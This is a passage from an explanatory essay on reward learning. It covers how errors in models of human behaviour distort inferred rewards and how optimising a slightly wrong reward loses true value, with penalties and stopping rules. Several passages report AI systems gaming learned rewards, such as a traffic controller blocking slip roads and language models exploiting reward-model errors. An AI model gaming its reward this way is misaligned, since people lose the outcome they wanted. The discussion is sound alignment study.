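The sensitivity theorems do not establish how often a slightly wrong behavioural model leads to a badly wrong reward. Whether caution is worth its drawbacks depends on this frequency.

### Which bad cases can designers exclude?

The proof about small prediction errors relies on rewards that make a person barely care which option they get. Skalse and Abate expect such rewards to be rare, both among people and among the answers a learner would give. In the café example, going was worth only 0.01 more to the person than staying, and a slight habit led the learner to infer the opposite preference. If going were worth 0.1 more, the person would go on 52.5 per cent of afternoons without the habit and 52 per cent with it. The learner would then infer a difference of 0.08, which has the right sign and is nearly correct.

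The results about a wrong discount factor or transition function are harder to avoid, because designers would have to restrict both the true and inferred rewards to a smaller class.

Restricting rewards to those that depend only on the state and the action doesn't remove the problem if arriving late is itself a state, because the bus passenger's dislike of lateness can attach to that state. Skalse and Abate note that, within this class, potential shaping and redistribution can still combine to change a reward without changing behaviour. The combined change depends on the transition function, so a learner with the wrong transition function can still infer a badly wrong reward. To keep its error in proportion, designers would also have to limit how strongly the learner assumes people can feel about any state, and the person's true feelings would have to fall within that limit.

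Designers could instead accept that bad cases exist and estimate how likely they are. Skalse and Abate outline this approach but leave most of the work to others. The estimate depends heavily on how people's rewards are distributed, as two invented distributions show.

In the earlier example, a person chooses between going straight home and going by way of the gym. Suppose the values people place on the direct trip, on going to the gym and on going home from the gym are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98 then reverses which route is better for only about 1 person in 660, and those people are close to indifferent between the two routes.

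The promotion has one immediate effect and a smaller daily effect, which adds up to half as much with a discount factor of 0.98 as with 0.99. If the immediate effect is typically 100 times as large as the daily one, the same error in the discount factor reverses whether the promotion is worth having for about 1 person in 10. Nobody has measured the real distribution, but this suggests that the danger is greater where small effects add up over a long time.

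### How a second environment helps

Observing a person in a second environment can separate rewards that produce the same behaviour in the first.

In a milder version of the two bus passengers, one values any ride at 1, late or not, while the other values a punctual ride at 3 and a late one at −17. Not travelling is worth 0 to both. On a line that is punctual 90 per cent of the time, a ride is worth 1 on average to each of them, so with β = 1 they both take the bus on 73 per cent of days. On a line that is punctual 80 per cent of the time, a ride is still worth 1 to the first passenger but averages −1 for the second, who therefore takes the bus on only 27 per cent of days. With unlimited data from both lines, a learner can work out the value of each kind of ride.

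The extra line also limits the error that a small mistake can cause. Suppose the learner thinks the more reliable line is punctual 89 per cent of the time. If it observes only that line, its error about late rides can be of any size. If it observes both lines, it infers that the passenger who minds lateness values a punctual ride at 3.4 and a late one at −18.8. The gap between these values is 11 per cent too large, and that percentage would be the same however strongly the passenger felt.

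This works only if the lines differ enough in punctuality. If the less reliable line is punctual 88 per cent of the time, the same mistake doubles the inferred gap, because the learner assumes a difference of one percentage point when the true difference is two.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2026, builds on the proofs that two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward. It lets the learner choose, from a fixed set, the environments in which it watches an expert perform the same task. The learner first cycles through the whole set to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly selects the environment expected to be most informative.

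In any of these environments, the most true reward that a policy based on the inferred reward can lose shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. In an environment outside the set, the policy may lose more, because parts of the reward that no demonstration could have revealed may matter there.

In simulated mazes, the learner did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did with 100. The guarantee does not cover the version that achieved this, which skipped the initial cycle. The learner often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that they have no preference among the other squares.

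These results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with bounded weights, and that the expert follows the maximum entropy model with a known amount of noise. The paper relaxes the second assumption by allowing the expert to be slightly mistaken about the task, or more or less random than the learner believes. The policy then loses additional reward in proportion to the reward the expert loses through its own mistakes, and more demonstrations never remove this loss.

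This is consistent with the sensitivity theorems. The mistaken expert must still behave, in every environment, exactly as the model predicts for a single reward close to the true one. Skalse and Abate had already proved that a noisy model tolerates this kind of error. With the settings used in the experiments, the guarantee also requires the two rewards to be within about 0.000005 of each other, where a reward can have a length of up to 1.

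A false belief can take someone far outside this allowance. Suppose the passenger who hates lateness is new in town and believes buses are always punctual. They expect every ride to be worth 3, so they take both lines equally often. A learner that assumes the passenger knows how reliable the buses are infers that a late ride is also worth 3 to them, when its true value is −17. This reward fits their behaviour on every line, so watching them on more lines would never expose the mistake.

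### Wrong assumptions about people's options

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye. The shopper doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes they saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

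To find out which mistakes of this kind do the most harm, the researchers simulated people demonstrating paths across four grids containing lava. Each person chose the best path from a limited list, while the learner assumed the choice came from a different list. The researchers tested 24 random pairs of lists for each kind of mistake. They measured regret relative to what the learner would have achieved if it had known the person's real options, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

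| Paths on the learner's list | Could the person choose the best path on either list? | Average regret | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's real options | Yes | 0.04 | – |
| All the real options and some false ones | Yes | −0.04 | – |
| Some real options and some false ones | Yes | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| All the real options and some false ones | No | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| Some real options and some false ones | No | 2.059 | 24.7 |

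The median regret was 0 for every kind of mistake, so the robot usually acted as well as it would have with the right list. The high average in the bottom row comes from a few cases with very high regret, where the person's choice is the worst path on the learner's list. For example, if someone can only choose between two long paths through lava, they pick the slightly better one. If the learner's list leaves out the worse path and includes shorter, safer ones that the person couldn't take, the learner infers that the person prefers long paths through lava.

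Some mistakes cancel on average. Swapping the two lists turns a case from the top row into one from the row below, with the opposite regret. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is 0 if the person would make the same choice from both lists and each pair of lists is as likely as the swapped pair.

One suggestion is for designers to assume that the person has a large set of options, because the worst disasters happen only when the learner leaves out something the person could have done. But this would not have helped the shopper, because the robot's mistake was to include among the options a packet the shopper hadn't noticed.

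Random lists in small grids can't show how often real learners make the worst kind of mistake, so the researchers added one example with a realistic bias. In it, a person takes the word "goal" to mean the end of the path. The person considers only paths that finish at the goal, and so demonstrates a long one that crosses lava. The learner infers that the person rejected a path that avoids the lava altogether, and the learner's regret is 0.67. An ordinary misunderstanding was enough to cause this, without strange feelings like Tom's about the gym.

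### How far real behaviour departs from the models

Even if tiny errors are usually harmless, the errors in current behavioural models can be large, partly because records of behaviour often omit information that people used when they acted. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but the records omit it, a standard learner infers that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

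The researchers then studied real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. Standard IRL matched 63 per cent of the clinicians' decisions when it used 14 clinical measurements and the time, and 55 per cent when it used only the time. When the researchers let the reward vary between patients, by as little as possible, to represent whatever the records had left out, the match rose to about 90 per cent. The learner needed less than half as much variation with all the measurements as with only the time.

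This doesn't prove that missing information explains the gap, because the method assumes that clinicians act almost optimally. It also fits each patient's adjustment to that patient's own record, so the adjustment could reflect clinicians' habits and mistakes as well as missing information. The results also don't show how wrong the standard reward was. But a model that fails to match more than a third of people's decisions is much further from the truth than the slightly wrong models in the theorems.

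Much of the reassuring evidence comes from simulated people, who may be easier to learn from than real ones. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to imitate demonstrations of physical tasks, such as walking or opening a door with a robot hand. The form of reward that worked best depended on whether the demonstrations came from trained programs or from humans. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are "not a good proxy for human data". However, they measured how well the agents performed the tasks, not whether they had inferred what a person wanted.

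Sometimes no reward can make a standard model fit. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) fits such a model to a simulated driver with limited attention, adjusting the reward, the noise and the discount factor to match the driver's behaviour as closely as possible. The resulting policy was still much noisier than the driver and sometimes never reached its destination. Designers can at least tell from a poor fit like this that the model is wrong, which they can't do from the perfect fit in the theorems.

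Some evidence from real people is more encouraging. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. A standard model, which assumes that people look ahead without limit when they plan, predicted 55 per cent of new actions in the crossing task and 63 per cent in the driving task. A model in which people look ahead a limited distance that depends on the situation predicted 65 and 72 per cent. Yet the researchers report that the two models inferred consistent rewards.

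In these tasks, a substantial error about how people plan seems to have had little effect on the inferred reward. But both models share other assumptions that could be wrong in the same way, so their agreement doesn't show that the reward was right.

### What would settle the question

A direct test needs real people whose reward function the experimenters know. Experimenters could pay participants according to a score and then compare the inferred reward with that score. The road-crossing task already has a suitable score, which rewards progress and finishing early, and penalises collisions.

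An experiment to test how likely the worst cases are would have to let the learner choose from a wide class of rewards, unlike in Hong and colleagues' landing game, because a narrow class may exclude the bad cases in advance. The experimenters would make the behavioural model wrong by known amounts and measure how the error in the reward grows, both where the learner watched people and in new environments. They would need to report the worst results as well as the average, since the median error can be zero even when a few errors are disastrous.

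Experimenters would also need many participants to show that failures are rare. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that a learner badly misreads fewer than 1 person in 100, they would need to test about 300 people and see no failures.

Even an experiment that pays participants for their score would settle the question only for limited tasks. Participants may care about things other than the score, such as finishing quickly, and payment can't reproduce what someone wants from a career or a cigarette. Ambitious value learning has to infer wants of that kind, and nobody has a known reward to compare with the inferred one.

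## How much does a small error in the reward cost once it is optimised?

A wrong reward does damage only when a system acts on it, and the amount depends on how hard the system optimises the reward and what other actions it could have taken. People can accept an imperfect behavioural model if they expect the damage to stay small, but not if they expect it to grow with the system's capability.

### From distance to regret

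Skalse and Abate measure the cost by comparing two policies, A and B. Suppose the inferred reward ranks B at least as high as A, so that a system might switch from A to B. The regret is the true reward that this switch loses. They prove that for every such pair

regret ≤ U × (true reward of the best policy − true reward of the worst) × (STARC distance)

where U is a constant that depends on the environment and the discount factor but not on the two rewards. They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant: for any two rewards, there is a pair of policies for which the switch loses at least that much. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret.

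The lower bound still allows some wrong rewards to be maximised without loss. Suppose someone values the café at 2, the park at 1 and staying at home at 0, and the learner infers 2, 0 and 1. The distance is 0.5, but both rewards put the café first, so the error does no harm until the café closes. The system then keeps the person at home instead of sending them to the park, and they lose 1, which is half of the range between their best and worst options. If someone likes only the café and the learner thinks they like the park just as much, the distance is again 0.5, but the system may send them to the park every day, and they would lose the whole range.

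Both bounds are relative to that range, so a large relative regret can be a small absolute loss, as it is for the person who barely prefers the café to staying at home. A wrong discount factor can cause a larger loss, because the more strongly Tom feels about going to the gym, the more he loses by going.

### A reward that is right almost everywhere

In a world with only three options and no later consequences, a constant U of about 2.3 is enough, so a distance of 0.05 can cause a loss of at most about 12 per cent of the range. With more options, a much smaller distance can cause a loss of the entire range.

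Suppose an assistant can book any of 10,000 restaurants for someone who would enjoy half of them, worth 1 each, and dislike the rest, worth −1 each. The inferred reward is right about every restaurant except one, which the person would dislike but the learner values at 2. The STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is only 0.015. But a system that maximises the inferred reward books that restaurant every time, and the person gets the worst possible result. With a million restaurants, the distance would be 0.0015 and the loss would be the same.

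Ordinary testing would probably miss the mistake. If the designers checked 100 restaurants at random, they would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no error. Regret can be high even when error on the training data is low, because average error weights each option by how often it comes up, whereas a maximiser picks the option with the highest inferred reward, however rare it is.

Developers of language models try to limit this problem in RLHF by training the model to maximise the learned reward minus a penalty, which is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its new and original behaviour. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without such a penalty the model may drift far from its original behaviour and exploit weaknesses in the reward. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its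 original probability times exp(reward/λ), so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation of the reward.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. The learned reward is 0.6 times the chance that an answer is acceptable plus 0.4 times a misleading feature that the training data happened to favour.

| Answer | Original probability | Chance of being acceptable | Misleading feature | Learned reward |
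|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the model's original answers, this reward looks good. Its correlation with acceptability is 0.88, and it ranks two different answers drawn at random correctly about 92 per cent of the time. The original model gives an acceptable answer with probability 0.743. Mild optimisation, at λ = 0.03, raises this to 0.86, mostly by replacing the second answer with the first. But the third answer has the highest reward, so harder optimisation makes it more common. The probability of an acceptable answer falls to 0.78 at λ = 0.01 and 0.55 at λ = 0.005, and it approaches 0.4 as λ approaches zero.

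### Why true reward rises and then falls

This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain it geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction within the solid.

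A simpler case shows the same geometry. An assistant plans up to ten free hours a week for someone who values each hour of exercise at 2 and each hour of reading at 1. The learner has inferred these values the wrong way round. Starting from an empty schedule, the assistant moves in the direction of the inferred reward, adding two hours of reading for every hour of exercise. True reward rises too, because the person values both activities. Once the schedule is full, it has 3⅓ hours of exercise and 6⅔ of reading, for a true reward of 13.3. The assistant can then increase the inferred reward only by replacing exercise with reading, so it ends with ten hours of reading and a true reward of 10.

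The limit of ten hours corresponds to a face of the solid. Before the path reaches a face, true reward rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. At each face it reaches, the path has to turn, and true reward may fall along the new direction.

If designers know that the angle between the inferred and true rewards is at most θ, they can stop in time. The rule is to stop when

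(gain in inferred reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the inferred reward)

This is the same as stopping once the path has turned more than 90° − θ away from the direction of the inferred reward. In the example, θ is about 37°. The gain per unit of distance starts at 2.24 and falls to 0.71 once the schedule is full. The threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34, so the assistant stops as soon as the schedule is full. In the restaurant example, where θ is under 2°, the system can drop the restaurants with low inferred rewards under this rule, but it must stop before it concentrates on the single highest one.

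Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule gives the stopping point with the best worst case when each step gains less for its length than the one before, as they expect of most optimisation methods. Stopping there can still lose a lot of value. If the inferred values of exercise and reading had been right, the person would have got 16.7 instead of 20.

They tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and worlds with random transitions. Each inferred reward was a mixture of the true reward and an unrelated random one. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, true reward fell after an initial rise. In the rest, full optimisation did at least as well as stopping at any earlier point. The rule prevented every fall, but lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the kind of world. The loss was smaller when the two rewards were close.

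The rule also needs a correct θ, because if the true angle is larger than the designers think, the result can be as bad as with no rule. A standard learner with a slightly wrong discount factor can't guarantee an angle below 60 degrees, so designers must get a useful θ from something other than the behavioural model, such as expert judgements of a sample of outcomes.

### Penalties for unusual behaviour

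The KL penalty needs no estimate of the error, but it doesn't always work. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. They prove that the penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high learned reward, with almost no penalty, while earning no more true reward than the original model.

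For example, suppose that under ordinary behaviour the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. An error above a million then has a probability of one in 10¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average learned reward, but its KL divergence from ordinary behaviour is only about 0.0003. Because the policy behaves normally almost all of the time, the true reward hardly changes. If the error were light-tailed instead, exceeding t with probability e⁻ᵗ, adding 10 in the same way would produce a divergence of about 10, however large the errors used.

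Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty raises true reward without limit. Two open reward models they examined were consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with an extreme reward, but a policy that produced the best example 1 per cent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a divergence of more than 13.

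This is only partly reassuring, because the error in real reward models is probably not independent of the true reward. Suppose the learned reward is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. Selecting for extremely high learned reward then yields mediocre answers whose errors happened to raise their learned reward, even if the tails are light.

A different penalty would catch the policy that exploits errors above a million. That policy makes certain outcomes 10¹³ times as likely as usual, but KL divergence depends only on the logarithm of this ratio. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the ratio itself, minus 1, over what the new policy does, and comes to about 10⁸ here. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend it for learned and hand-written rewards alike. They start from a reward that has a correlation r with the true reward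 under some baseline behaviour. If both gains are measured in standard deviations under the baseline, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in inferred reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

In the restaurant example, with random booking as the baseline, the correlation is above 0.999 and 1 − r² is about 0.0009. Always booking the overrated restaurant gains 2 in inferred reward, but χ² is 9,999, so the square root is 3 and the bound allows a loss of 1, which is exactly what the person loses. If the system instead books at random among the 5,001 restaurants with positive inferred rewards, χ² is about 1 and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.97.

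The penalty's effect also depends on what it measures. RLHF penalises differences in the action chosen at each step. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the inferred reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, slightly lower doses at each step together pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in occupancy, which is how often the system reaches each state and takes each action there. In each of their five test environments, the inferred reward correlated with the true one under ordinary behaviour, but maximising it made the true reward much lower. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

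| Environment | Baseline behaviour | Wrong reward, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

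In the traffic simulation, for instance, the system was supposed to shorten journeys but was rewarded for average speed. With no penalty, its cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move freely, but either penalty prevented this.

In the pandemic experiment, the wrong reward left out the political cost of restrictions, and even the better penalty achieved little of what was possible because good policies were far from the baseline. For the chatbot, each answer is a single action, so the two kinds of penalty differ only in their formula, and the difference in results is within the noise. The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty by its effect on true reward, which a designer normally can't observe. Their theorem gives the right strength for the χ² penalty, but using it requires knowing r.

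### Experiments with overoptimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they let a large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the true score. In one method, best-of-n, the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The true score followed

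true reward = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. This rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, so a system that reaches four times the divergence of the peak has lost everything it gained. Larger reward models and more data gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

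With reinforcement learning instead, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It ended the optimisation sooner, but the true reward at any given divergence was no higher than without it. More capable language models gained less from optimisation because they started out better, but did not overoptimise more.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, measured how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the learned reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The gain in true reward grew roughly in proportion to

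√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. This formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation, and it held with noisy labels and with different methods of optimisation.

If K is much larger than log M, the extra optimisation cannot help and may do harm. More data raises the limit only slowly. According to the formula, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about 10¹² comparisons, because log M must quadruple.

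### Where the errors came from

None of these experiments tested a reward whose error came from a wrong model of human behaviour. The errors that Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues measured came from limited data and small reward models. Their simulated evaluators judged by the true reward, apart from some random noise in the labels. Karwowski and colleagues generated their errors at random, and Laidlaw and colleagues mostly used hand-written rewards. The results show what optimisation does to a reward that is already wrong, whatever the cause, but not how wrong a reward inferred from real people will be.

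Simulations by Freedman and colleagues and by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In both studies, a learner sometimes lost most of the available reward because its model of the person was wrong. Both used small grid worlds, so they don't show how the loss changes as systems gain more options.

The source of the error also affects how well designers can choose θ for the stopping rule and r for the χ² penalty. If the error comes from too little data, they can estimate its size by testing the reward on comparisons they did not use for training, although this can miss rare errors like the overrated restaurant. If it comes from a wrong behavioural model, the new comparisons contain the same mistakes as the old ones. The user who approved of a hacked restaurant booking will approve of the next one, so the learned reward will predict their answers well, and designers will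 set θ too low or r too high.

The misleading feature in Gans's example could arise either way. If a few answers with the feature happened to win their comparisons, more data would remove its influence. If evaluators consistently prefer answers with the feature, as they might with a confident tone, more data would only strengthen the inference that people want it. Measuring that error requires checking whether the answers are acceptable without relying on the same evaluators' impressions.
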